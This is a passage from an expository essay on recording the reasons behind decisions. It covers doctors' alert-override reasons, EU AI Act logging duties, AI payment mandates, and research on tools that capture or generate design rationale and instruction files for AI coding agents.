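Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, went further and checked whether doctors' reasons were true. They studied practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software required a reason for overriding a serious interaction warning. They reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, and judged 68% medically appropriate. For those, they looked in the patient's chart for evidence of the stated reason.

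| Reason chosen | Evidence in the chart | Cases with that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The doctor ordered the right test in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | The doctor changed the dose, or monitored the patient and changed it if necessary | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | Enough time had passed since the patient started the newer drug | 63 of 78 (81%) |

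"Will monitor" was the most common entry and the least reliable. It is a promise, which a doctor can make sincerely and then forget. The software may be part of the problem. Wright and colleagues found that doctors usually had to order the monitoring separately after closing the warning. Only one of the ten organisations they studied let doctors order it from the warning itself, and only for a few interactions. The promise is still useful to a hospital because somebody can check a week later whether the test took place, which is easier than checking whether a doctor weighed the benefit against the risk.

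An empty answer didn't always mean the doctor had no reason. In 80 of the 496 cases, the doctor chose "other" and left the text box blank. Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of these, most often that the patient had received both drugs before. These doctors may have seen no point in typing what the chart already contained. The sample also consists of the doctors who overrode alerts most, so the results may be worse than for doctors in general.

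*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examines a more specific reason, "inaccurate warning". In the intensive care units of one American hospital, clinicians could override a warning without explanation or choose a reason from a short menu. Only 1% of overrides carried this reason. Reviewers checked 93 of them and found that 66% were appropriate. But none of the 15 that concerned drug interactions were appropriate, because each of those patients faced a real risk. The clinicians may have honestly believed that close monitoring in intensive care made the warning irrelevant, and chosen a label that misstated this view.

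### Menus and free text

A menu limits people to preset reasons, while a text box lets them explain what is unusual about the case. Clinicians who have both seldom type. They wrote an explanation for 3.6% of the overrides that Slight and colleagues examined. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports free text for 0.6% of overrides at another hospital. At the two Saudi hospitals the figure was below 0.5%, and 68% of the roughly 13,500 typed entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who had to type something often entered a space or random characters.

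The typed comments that do make sense can be very informative. One doctor in Samal and colleagues' trial wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended type of drug had once caused the patient a dangerous swelling. The next doctor could not learn this from a general menu option. Comments can also expose faults in the software. In *Cranky comments*, a hospital system's researchers read annoyed clinicians' comments and found malfunctions in 26% of all the warning rules in use.

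Better menus help somewhat. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* cites earlier work in which customising the options raised the rate of appropriate responses by about 12%. Wright and colleagues suggest that shorter menus might also reduce random choices. But a menu can still be too vague, and *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports that pharmacists who review orders often find prescribers' reasons ambiguous.

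### Disagreeing with a machine and approving its plan

Warnings interrupt a doctor's work, just as requests to approve an AI's plan interrupt a manager's. If the interruptions are frequent, both may respond without reading. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) argues that overriding becomes an automatic reaction, with limited conscious intention. A clinician who overrides a warning this way has hardly made a decision, so the reason they choose doesn't explain why they overrode it.

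Unlike the manager who says "go ahead", the doctor disagrees with the machine. She chose the drug before the warning appeared, usually for some purpose, so she usually has a reason to give. The manager may have no view on step 6. If people who disagree with a computer often enter filler, people who go along with it could easily do so more often, and "looks fine" would pass as a reason for almost any plan.

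On the other hand, doctors see many warnings they consider pointless. A manager who has to give a reason only before the agent erases something would be asked far less often, and might take the question more seriously. Nobody in these studies had to justify agreeing with a computer, so we can't tell from them which effect would be stronger.

Requiring a reason for only one choice may push people toward the other. In Samal and colleagues' trial, doctors could avoid giving a reason by postponing the warning. If the clinic required a reason for rejecting a plan but not for approving it, approval would become the easiest way to avoid giving one.

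### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. Four articles, as published in 2024, set the following requirements for logs and human oversight.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's provider | Build it so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
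| 14 | The system's provider | Design it so that people can oversee it, and can disregard or reverse its output |
| 19 | The system's provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | Give oversight to competent people, and keep the logs under its control for at least the same period |

None of these articles requires people to record why they accepted or rejected the AI's output. Article 12 comes closest. It requires systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features to log who verified a match, but not that person's reasons.

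The duties in the table don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments delayed the rules but changed little of substance.

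Changing a booking service would probably not make the clinic's coding agent count as high-risk. Even if it did, the clinic could delete the log after six months, long before a new programmer wondered why deleted appointments disappear immediately.

Article 86 comes closer to a duty to give reasons. It entitles people affected by certain decisions to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. That gives an organisation a motive to keep its reasons, but the organisation could instead write them after somebody complains. American courts are stricter with government agencies. As Brandes recounts, the Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges should assess an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those reasons but may not supply new ones.

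The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send the affected user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" and to file a version in a public database, which held more than 4.7 billion statements by November 2026. Brandes's 25 examples from that database suggest that platforms behave much like busy doctors. In 18 examples, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of its decision so that it could upload the form. The sample is too small to show how common such entries are, but it does show that a legal duty doesn't prevent them.

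### Signing for an AI's purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases made by AI agents, includes no request for reasons. The buyer signs a *mandate*, a digital document stating what the agent may buy. If she is present, she sees and signs for the final basket. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and its accompanying overview describe the process for purchases made while she is away.

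1. She gives the agent a task, such as buying two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000.
2. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants.
3. She checks this and confirms her identity, for instance with a fingerprint, on a screen that no AI model controls.
4. Her approval creates a signed "open" mandate, which lists her conditions and identifies the agent.
5. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase.
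6. The merchant compares the purchase with her conditions and must reject it if any of them fails. The companies that handle the payment make a similar check on a linked mandate.

The buyer never has to say why she wants the tickets. She states her intent, and the protocol turns part of it into an executable record that a computer can test against the result. This works only for precisely defined conditions. A computer can easily compare a price with $1,000, but "near the stage" needs a definition, such as a list of rows. The mandate also omits anything she forgets to mention, such as being abroad on the night of the second concert. The clinic's manager would have had the same trouble with the insurer.

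The signature doesn't determine who pays when something goes wrong. AP2 is meant to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish liability, and version 0.2 leaves the handling of disputes to others. If the agent spent $1,400, for example, the buyer could use the evidence to show that she had authorised only $1,000. If it spent $950 on seats that met her conditions, the merchant could show that she had approved them.

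The buyer and the merchant both have a selfish reason to want a good record, because they may end up in a dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that the buyer takes 30 seconds to set her limits, and that one purchase in 200 would cost her $100 if she couldn't prove them. Setting limits then saves her an average of 50 cents per purchase, or $60 for each hour of work. The person who does the work gets the benefit, which was rarely true of design rationale. The merchant can also refuse an order that has no mandate, much as a Linux maintainer can refuse an unexplained change.

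Fear of blame is not enough to make people give real reasons. Doctors can face malpractice claims, yet many of their override reasons were still poor. Claims are rare and come long after the override, whereas a merchant checks every mandate before completing the sale. Liability can also encourage people to write whatever protects them. "Benefit outweighs risk" would look good in court whether or not the doctor had weighed anything. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues (2025), in which some described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

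A signed limit is less open to this problem because it is a commitment, not a report. If the clinic's manager had expected to quarrel with the agent's supplier over any damage, she might have spent a minute on her instructions and signed "reduce storage, but erase no patient data without asking me". That limit would have stopped step 6 even though she never mentioned the insurer.

### What a record for outsiders should contain

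An outsider such as a patient, insurer or regulator needs different things from a record than a colleague does. Brandes argues that a good record lets an outsider explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. In his view, IBIS, QOC and architecture decision records all leave out details that outsiders need: who had the authority to decide and under what rule, how far the result applies, what it doesn't prove, and where someone can object. These omissions are understandable, since a design team normally records its own choice and can change its mind.

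He derives ten questions from the four uses. Suppose that after the insurer's complaint, the clinic's manager restores the 30-day period and answers them.

| Question | The clinic's answer |
|---|---|
| What did somebody propose, and who? | The manager proposed keeping deleted appointments for 30 days |
| Why wasn't the matter already settled? | Patients expect deletion at once, but the insurer may dispute a charge |
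| What material did the decision rest on? | The insurer's contract and its letter about the disputed charge |
| Who or what decided? | The manager; the agent only changed the setting |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Keep data only as long as a contract requires; this contract requires 30 days |
| What is the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | A 30-day period for deleted appointments, while this contract lasts |
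| What does the result not establish? | That the clinic may keep deleted messages for 30 days too |
| What has to stay true? | The insurer still has 30 days to dispute a charge |
| Can somebody repeat the decision? | The 30 days follow from the contract, but how much privacy matters is the manager's judgment |
| How can somebody challenge it? | A patient with a safety concern can ask the manager for earlier erasure |

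Several of these answers would prevent mistakes described earlier. The fourth separates the manager's decision from the agent's work. A programmer can see from the seventh that the period shouldn't be applied to other data, and a later reader can see from the eighth when the reason no longer applies.

But a form with ten fields encourages the same filler as a doctor's menu. Brandes found such filler in the five example records supplied with his own earlier format. The records covered quite different subjects, yet their sections on how to challenge a decision were identical. A computer can check that the fields contain text and that the dates agree, but a person must read the answers to judge whether they are specific enough.

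Even a careful reader can't detect a well-made lie. Brandes showed this by taking an invented record of a disputed decision and rewriting the dissenting vote as agreement. The false version passed all his automatic checks and read convincingly. Only a separate record, such as the log of the original votes, would have exposed it. Slight and colleagues similarly needed the patients' charts to find out whether doctors had kept their promises.

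Brandes hasn't tested whether the ten answers help real readers or how long they take to write. He recommends such a record only when the question was open and people who took no part in the decision will rely on the result and could easily read too much into it. An ordinary log entry is enough when the agent compresses the clinic's old files. Erasing appointments calls for the fuller record because it affects patients and the insurer, who had no part in the decision.

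## Can AI record intent cheaply and accurately?

The coding agent is an obvious candidate to write that fuller record, since it took part in the conversation and can draft a page in seconds. *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding* (Osmani, 2024) suggests telling an AI tool to keep a file in the project that records what it did, how and why. Osmani found such logs very useful in his own work, but he also told programmers to review them regularly, because they remain responsible for the logs' accuracy.

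Researchers and companies have since built tools that leave people with less to write. These tools get the reasons from different sources, so they make different kinds of mistakes.

### Keeping the conversation

The simplest method is to store what people type to an agent and link it to the result. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for each line of code an agent writes. If the clinic's manager discusses retention with the agent and then types "go with the second option", no one could understand the decision from that message alone, so Tracybot stores it with the messages that led up to it.

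1. Tracybot saves hidden snapshots of the program before and after the agent edits it, which separates the agent's changes from the programmer's.
2. It groups the message that set off the change with the earlier messages that planned it and the agent's replies. Albu and colleagues call this group a *Tasklet*.
3. When the programmer commits the change, Tracybot attaches a note that connects the commit to the snapshots. Colleagues who download the code get the same links.
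4. Anyone who later clicks on a line can read the Tasklet behind it, along with older Tasklets that changed the same line.

None of this takes effort from the programmer, but the grouping is crude. With Claude Code and Codex, Tracybot treats up to five earlier messages as planning if they changed no files. If the manager mentioned the insurer seven messages before the change, the Tasklet won't include that message.

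A programmer can also export a Tasklet as a decision record. Tracybot fills in the conversation, the options the agent offered and the one the programmer chose. It leaves the reasons for the decision and its consequences blank because they need human judgment. Yet Albu and colleagues also argue that conversations with agents contain what somebody decided, why, and what they ruled out, which is exactly what a decision record should contain. The session in which the manager typed only "go ahead" contained no reason, so a program that always filled in that section would have had to invent one. Leaving it blank is safer, but the programmer then has to write the hardest part.

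Tracybot also marks a record "accepted" once the programmer commits the code and "superseded" once none of the Tasklet's lines remain. This automates Nygard's rule for changed decisions, but the status depends on the code rather than the policy. If a programmer rewrote the booking service from scratch and kept the 30 days, the record would become "superseded" although the policy still held. If the insurer's contract ended, the record would stay "accepted".

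There is little evidence so far that Tasklets help anyone. Albu and colleagues surveyed 24 people, 19 of whom had at most two years of professional experience. Twenty-one gave the design at least 4 out of 6 for representing a developer's intent clearly. But the respondents judged only screenshots, so their ratings can't show whether the program would help somebody understand an unfamiliar change.

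Several companies offer something similar. Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, attaches a note to each commit that lists which lines came from which agent session. The note links to the session, which is kept outside the code's history, either on the programmer's computer or in a separate store. This keeps the project small, but if the session is lost, the note is left with a dead link, like those in old commit messages.

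In an example from Git AI's *Prompt + Context Store*, somebody asks why a program doesn't use a ready-made component to send usage data. An AI model that can read the stored session answers that the engineer had told the agent not to delay the program's exit while it sent the data. A model that can read only the code describes how the files fit together but doesn't explain the choice. The example comes from the seller, but it shows that the method works best when engineers have to state a requirement anyway to get the right program, because recording it then takes no extra work.

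Cursor, a coding tool company, sells a feature called Cursor Blame that shows a short summary of the conversation behind a line of code. Albu and colleagues object that a summary omits the options people considered and the reasons for their choice. In *Cursor 2.4*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer found the summary empty and called the feature "much less useful without prompt info". The feature also credited the customer with 30% of a change that the customer said the agent had written entirely.

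Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft of a common format for such data. A record can be little more than a file name, a range of lines and a label for whoever wrote them. A link to the conversation is optional, there is no standard field for reasons, and each tool's makers decide where to store the records. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a short assessment by a technology consultancy, reports early interest from teams that want to know whether a person or an AI changed their code. A team can answer that question without knowing why anyone made the change.

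The table compares these tools with PromptTrace, which Albu and colleagues also examined.

| Tool or format | What a line of code leads to | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Tracybot | The planning and final messages for one change | Those messages and the agent's replies in full |
| Git AI | A whole session | The full session or a summary |
| Cursor Blame | A whole session | A short summary |
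| PromptTrace | One message | The message and the change it produced |
| Agent Trace | A conversation, if the record has a link | Whatever the tool displays |

A single message may be just "go ahead", while a session may cover a whole day of unrelated tasks. Tracybot's grouping is meant to produce units of a useful size between the two.

### Turning meetings into decision records

A tool that stores conversations with an agent misses what people decide among themselves. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) presents a program that reads a meeting transcript and drafts architecture decision records in Nygard's format. An AI model first lists the decisions it finds. It then checks the list for duplicates, omissions and items too small to deserve a record, and revises it. Finally, it searches the web and a collection of other projects' decision records for related material, and writes the drafts.

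da Silva and Gama tried this on five transcripts, four from student teams and one from a team of senior researchers. Senior architects read the same transcripts and listed 23 decisions. GADR produced 17 records, some broad enough to cover more than one decision, and together they covered about 18 of the 23. It missed some of the smaller decisions. For two of the teams, it also found decisions that the transcript supported and the architects had left out. This is a good result for work that most of NYNEX's trainees gave up after a meeting or two.

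GADR's mistakes are more troubling than its omissions because a reader can't see them. It sometimes recorded tentative talk as an accepted decision. One participant pointed out that the team had discussed a Python script only as a possibility. At the clinic, somebody might say "let's just hang on to it for a month" as a stopgap until they can ask the insurer, and a later programmer would find it recorded as an accepted 30-day policy.

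GADR also added facts that nobody had mentioned. Its record for an online game listed requirements of 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Da Silva and Gama traced these figures to another project's decision record, which GADR had looked up for background. Elsewhere it cited "93% industry adoption", which was not in the transcript either.

Fifteen participants assessed the drafts for their own projects, making 55 judgments in all. They agreed with the recorded decision in 52 and found the record clear and complete in 51. They remembered the meetings, so they were well placed to notice if a decision was recorded incorrectly. But a clear and complete record can still contain invented numbers, and the ratings don't show how many of these the participants noticed.

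GADR makes the old proposal to film every meeting look more practical. No programmer would watch all the video to find the reason for one decision, but an AI model can read the transcripts in minutes.

But a complete log isn't a usable record. The clinic's transcript would contain every remark about deleted appointments, including those people took back five minutes later, and the programmer needs to know which remarks stood. A person or a program has to judge which remarks were decisions and which reasons counted, and GADR made some of its worst mistakes in that judgment. The log also contains only what people said. Everyone at the clinic's meeting knew about the receptionist's mistake, so they had no need to mention it.

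If each sentence of a record linked to the passage it is based on, a reader could check the judgment, much as Compendium's users at NASA could click from an argument to the video of the discussion. Readers could also easily spot a sentence with no source passage, such as the one about 5,000 daily users.

### Gathering reasons from old documents

For most existing software, nobody stored the conversations or recorded the meetings. Sun and colleagues built their tool, Argus, for this situation. It collects the documents connected with a commit and asks an AI model to label each sentence that states the goal of the change, the need for it, or an alternative the developers considered but didn't use. The model then writes a short summary of each.

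Before testing Argus, two of the researchers read the documents for their 63 commits. The documents stated a need for only 34 of the commits, so even a perfect program could not have found the need for the other 29 in them. They stated alternatives for only nine commits and a constraint, such as the insurer's rule, for none. Of 2,602 relevant sentences, 253, or about one in ten, contained some part of the rationale, and 146 of those gave the goal. Some of the missing reasons may be in e-mails or chat messages, which Sun and colleagues didn't examine.

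Two measures describe how well a program finds the reasons that do exist. *Recall* is the share of the real reasons that it finds, and *precision* is the share of its results that are real reasons. Suppose ten sentences in the clinic's old e-mails explain the 30 days, and a program marks 18 sentences, including nine of those ten. Its recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and its precision is 9 out of 18, or 50%.

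Argus came close to these figures. In the test on 50 commits, it assigned 164 of the 176 correct labels, a recall of 93.2%. It also assigned 155 incorrect labels, so its precision was 51.4%. Sun and colleagues deliberately favoured recall, because Argus can't summarise a reason it has missed, but a reader can ignore an irrelevant sentence.

The wrong labels were not spread evenly, however.

| What Argus looked for | Right | Wrong | Missed | Precision |
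|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 105 | 32 | 5 | 77% |
| Need | 51 | 79 | 5 | 39% |
| Alternatives | 8 | 44 | 2 | 15% |

The documents mentioned alternatives for only five of the 50 commits, but Argus also described alternatives for nine others. In one discussion, it mistook a workaround for a possible solution, although the next comment explained that the program already contained it. In another case, it labelled the solution that the developers had adopted as an unused alternative.

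Argus ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. When newer models were given the same instructions, precision fell to 42% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Gemini 3 Flash. Rewriting the instructions for each model raised precision to 52% and 33%. Much stronger models have come out since and may well make fewer of these mistakes, but they still can't find reasons that nobody wrote down.

### AI-written reasons and experts' reasons

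An AI model can also suggest reasons without any record of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, collected 100 architecture problems from the programming sites Stack Overflow and GitHub, along with the decisions people reached and their arguments. They had five models generate arguments for the decisions and compared these with the experts' arguments.

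The models produced 63% to 72% of the experts' arguments, depending on the method. About 27% of the models' arguments matched an expert's, about two-thirds were helpful points that the experts hadn't mentioned, and only 1.6% to 3.2% were potentially misleading. The models included GPT-4 and several weaker ones, so current models would probably do better. Krijgsman and colleagues made a similar comparison for Sdlicit, their system for writing requirements and decision records. They report a "fair amount" of matching with reference records, though they used an AI model to judge the matches.

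Sound arguments that the experts overlooked are useful to somebody who still has to decide, but in a record of why a decision was made they can mislead the reader. A model that has to explain the clinic's 30 days could mention the insurer, privacy, the cost of storage, and patients who delete an appointment by mistake. All of these are reasonable justifications, but only the insurer led to the choice. A reader might catch a weak model's mistake because the argument is silly, but a strong model would offer four good arguments, and the reader couldn't tell which one was the actual reason. It would help if the tool marked which reasons came from a document and which the model had inferred.

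### Listing the agent's own assumptions

Wu's AssumptionMiner avoids this difficulty by describing the finished code instead of past reasoning. After a model writes a program, AssumptionMiner has it list every choice that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative for each. AssumptionMiner links each choice to the lines of code that implement it. If the user prefers an alternative, the model rewrites only those lines.

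The best openly available setup scored 0.66 on a strict test, in which it had to name the same assumption as the reference list. It scored 0.816 on a looser test, in which it only had to notice an assumption of the right kind, such as one about handling errors. Comments in the code scored 0.079 on the strict test and 0.225 on the looser one, so reading them is a poor substitute.

These scores mostly measure agreement with another AI, because GPT-4o wrote the reference list and two developers checked it for only 30 of the 180 tasks. Those 30 tasks contain all 13 assumptions about stored data and security, and the models did worse on these than on most other kinds. One model's output omitted that a program kept its user accounts only in memory and would lose them when it stopped. In another case, the output listed a one-hour expiry for login sessions, but the code had no expiry, so anyone who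 relied on that output would leave a security hole open.

A programmer could catch an error like this by reading the code, or by running it and waiting an hour, but nobody can run a test to find out why a team chose 30 days last year. The links from assumptions to code would make checking the code quicker if they were more reliable. On the tasks that developers had checked, AssumptionMiner's standard method found the right lines for 57% of the assumptions, and a version with an extra AI step found them for 64%.

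Changing an assumption was riskier. Rewriting only the affected lines changed less code than editing or rewriting the whole function, but 17% of the resulting programs were invalid, while the larger edits always produced valid code. Most failures occurred because another assumption depended on the changed one and was left referring to code that no longer existed.

### What does checking cost?

People who tried the old notations gave much of their attention to unbundling, classifying, naming and linking ideas. AI models now do all four in seconds, with little or no interruption. But they still misclassify ideas, as when GADR recorded a suggestion as a decision, and a person has to notice the mistakes.

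da Silva and Gama expect reviewing a draft to take less effort than writing one. That is plausible, though they didn't time either task, and they found that GADR's longer drafts needed more review. Wu provides a rough measurement. Two developers each spent about four hours checking 111 assumptions, or a little over two minutes per assumption. By contrast, Sun and colleagues spent 82.9 hours labelling documents and writing reference summaries for 63 commits, which is nearly 80 minutes per commit. Two people labelled every sentence, so an ordinary team would need much less time. Even so, it is slow work to establish the reasons for a change from documents when you can't ask the person who made it.

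Checking an AI-drafted record can take less time than the record saves. In the earlier example, each record lost 10.4 minutes, mainly because writing it took 15 minutes. Suppose instead that an AI drafts the record, a person checks it in two minutes, and a link from the code raises the chance of finding it from 50% to 90%. If the other numbers stay the same, the formula for a record's value gives an average saving of 0.2 × 0.9 × 66 = 11.9 minutes for four minutes of checking and upkeep, a net gain of 7.9 minutes.

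If nobody checks the draft and it is right only half the time, a reader who finds it saves 0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 60 = 30 minutes on average. The expected saving from the record is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 5.4 minutes. Checking the draft therefore adds 6.5 minutes to the expected saving, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. It probably isn't worthwhile if the person has to reread the whole conversation.

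Automatic tools also produce far more records, most of which people will need less often. If somebody needs only one record in fifty, instead of one in five, the same check saves less than a minute on average. It makes sense to let the software store everything and to check only the records of decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as erasing patients' data.

The person whose intent is being recorded also has to check the draft promptly. The office manager can say on the same afternoon whether "a month" was a decision or a stopgap, while a programmer who opens the draft a year later can only judge whether it sounds plausible. The choice blindness experiments suggest that even the manager may accept a well-written reason that was never hers. Asking her to write her own reason in one sentence before she sees the draft would give her something to compare it with.

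### What else is in the log?

Logging everything people say to an agent creates problems that a one-page record mostly avoids. Storage is the least serious of these. Some respondents to Albu and colleagues' survey worried about storage in large projects, but text takes up little space, and Tracybot doesn't share snapshots of files that the programmer never commits.

Privacy is harder to protect. Suppose a patient complains that the clinic kept an appointment she had deleted, and the office manager pastes the complaint into a conversation with the agent. The clinic will erase the patient's next deleted appointment after 30 days, but her name and complaint may stay in the session log for years. Before saving a session, Git AI's store scans it for personal data and passwords and removes or flags what it finds. Such a filter can recognise a telephone number more easily than a remark that identifies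 the receptionist. The store also shows sessions only to engineers who can read the code. This protects patients, but it could shut out the office manager, the one person likely to know whether the insurer's contract is still in force.

Employers can use the same data to judge employees. Cursor Blame shows what percentage of a change came from each person and each AI model, and Git AI advertises that companies can measure how much agent-written code survives. Some participants in the Tracybot survey warned that companies could misuse such links to monitor developers.

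With the older systems, people could protect themselves by leaving an awkward reason out of the record. They can't do that once a tool has stored the conversation, so they may become more careful about what they type, though none of these studies measured whether they do. For example, a manager who knows that her employer keeps every session might phone a colleague to discuss the dispute they lost because of the receptionist, and then type only "keep deleted appointments for 30 days".

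## Are the records worth more when AI agents read them?

Few people opened the old design records, so the people who wrote them gained little. A coding agent could change that. It starts each session with no memory of the last one, and it can read the project's records in seconds. If the clinic's manager writes down the insurer's rule on Monday, the agent may need it on Tuesday, when she asks it to save storage again. She would then benefit from her own note, and most of the mismatch Grudin described would disappear.

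Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, point out that human newcomers learn a project over weeks by reading the code and talking to colleagues. They then need the records less, but an agent never learns the project well enough to reach that point. In the formula for a record's value, this raises *n*, the number of times a reader needs the record. Having agents as readers can also raise *f*, the chance of finding the record, because the software can load it automatically.

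The usual place for such a record is an *instruction file*, a text file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that many coding agents load before they start work. It typically describes the main folders, gives the commands for building and testing the program, and sets rules. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source projects with such files, only months after the format became standard. Buchgeher and colleagues had found architecture decision records in 921 projects, twelve years after Nygard's post. The two searches differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people will write things down for a reader that will soon act on them.

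### What do people write for agents, and what do agents read?

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files on GitHub, found that 74% of the directives gave no reason, and that only 11% of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of their rules. The clinic's file would probably contain "Keep deleted appointments for 30 days" but leave out the insurer.

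Agents rarely open the older kinds of record. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 times that an agent searched, read or wrote documentation. Instruction files accounted for 35% of these and the agents' own plans and notes for 25%. The older kinds, architecture documents and decision records, together accounted for 4%. Many of the projects may have had no decision records to open, and the count omits files that the software loads automatically. Still, teams can't rely on agents to read decision records kept in a separate folder unless the instruction file points to it.

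Gao and Chen also found that after consulting a document, agents ran a test within their next three actions 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in the same sessions. The difference remained after Gao and Chen controlled for the stage of the work. This gives no sign that the agents checked the documents, though it doesn't prove that they trusted them too much.

### Do instruction files help?

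Gloaguen and colleagues ran the main evaluation. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and had four coding agents try each task without an instruction file, with the developers' file, and with an AI-generated file. The researchers also used 300 tasks from popular projects that had no instruction files of their own. An agent succeeded if its finished program passed a set of tests.

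| File | Change in success compared with no file | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' file, lesser-known projects | 2.4% higher | Up to 19% higher |
| AI-generated file, lesser-known projects | 2% lower | 23% higher |
| AI-generated file, popular projects | 0.5% lower | 20% higher |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-generated ones. The extra cost arose partly because agents followed the instructions in the files by running more tests, searching more files and using the recommended tools. For example, agents used the package installer uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Descriptions of the project's layout, which most of the files included, didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

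Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result from 288 runs on three projects. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without the file and 56% with it, while Codex solved 59% without it and 57% with it. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents failed because they programmed something badly, and no fact in an instruction file would have helped. The experiment was so small that, by Khatri's simulation, it would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time.

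An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which Khatri summarises, found that agents with an AGENTS.md file finished sooner and produced less text. One of Khatri's projects suggests how this can happen even if the success rate stays the same. The project's file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the work took about a quarter less time. That comparison covers only five tasks, and there was no such saving with Codex. But a file with one such fact could easily save time, while a file full of general advice gives the agent more to read and do.

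The choice of tasks also matters, because an instruction file can change the result only on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. These borderline tasks differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for only one of them, so two studies that use different agents can easily disagree. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in both evaluations.

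A larger limitation for design rationale is that these evaluations judged only whether the program passed its tests. Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI model rewrite each task as a detailed description with precise specifications, so the agent had little need for anything the developers had left unsaid. If the clinic's agent erases every deleted appointment immediately and nobody has written a test about the insurer, this kind of evaluation would count the program as a success.

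### Rules, reasons and rejected options

Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, tested what happens when a coding agent needs a fact that isn't in the code. They wrote three small programs, each with a rule that the code didn't enforce. One, an access-control program, applied its rules in the order it received them, but its designers intended that the highest-priority rule should apply and that a refusal should override a permission of equal priority. A weak AI model had to add a function that followed the intended rule. It failed all three attempts on each program when it had only the code, and succeeded in all three when a description stated the intention. Descriptions that only restated readable code made no difference. Documentation also made no difference on real issues in ten existing projects when the agent could see the source code.

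Because the researchers built the three programs so that nobody could succeed without the description, the result doesn't show how often such facts matter. It is consistent with the example of the insurer's rule, which isn't in the clinic's code either.

*Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) measured how often an agent followed a team's recorded product decisions. Compliance rose by 49 percentage points when the agent could look the decisions up, and most of the gain came from decisions that weren't visible in the code. But the study used only eight tasks. The agent with access to the records also wrote a specification first and consulted the records while it worked, so the records alone may not explain the whole gain.

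Without a written rule, agents copy the code around them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave four agents a choice between two equally correct ways of writing a new feature. When all the existing code used the way the agents didn't normally prefer, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials. In another test with uniform existing code, agents followed a written rule that claimed priority over that code in 59 of 60 trials, and a code example without the rule in 38 of 60. Zhu and colleagues point out that existing code shows what earlier programmers chose but rarely why, so an agent can't tell a constraint from a habit. If the clinic asked for a way to delete messages to doctors, an agent might well copy the 30 days from appointments, even though the insurer has no interest in messages.

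None of these experiments compared a rule alone with the same rule plus its reason. The reason would probably help mainly in cases the rule's author didn't foresee, such as deleted messages or a dispute still open on the thirtieth day, but this is a guess.

The evidence about rejected options is somewhat better. In *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), AI models repeatedly chose improvements from a catalogue and often proposed ones they had already used or rejected. Listing those items without an explanation changed little. Explaining that the items were already in use or had failed cut the rate of repeat proposals from 30% to 9%, and adding an instruction not to propose them cut it to 3%. The task was narrow optimisation rather than software design, but the result suggests a possible use for the rejected options recorded in IBIS and QOC. Human programmers rarely look for them, but an agent that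 starts each day with no memory of earlier work is likely to propose a rejected option again.

Stetsenko's proposal, Lore, stores rejected options and constraints in commit messages as labelled lines that a program can search. For the clinic, the message might contain these lines.

- **Intent:** Keep deleted appointments long enough to answer the insurer
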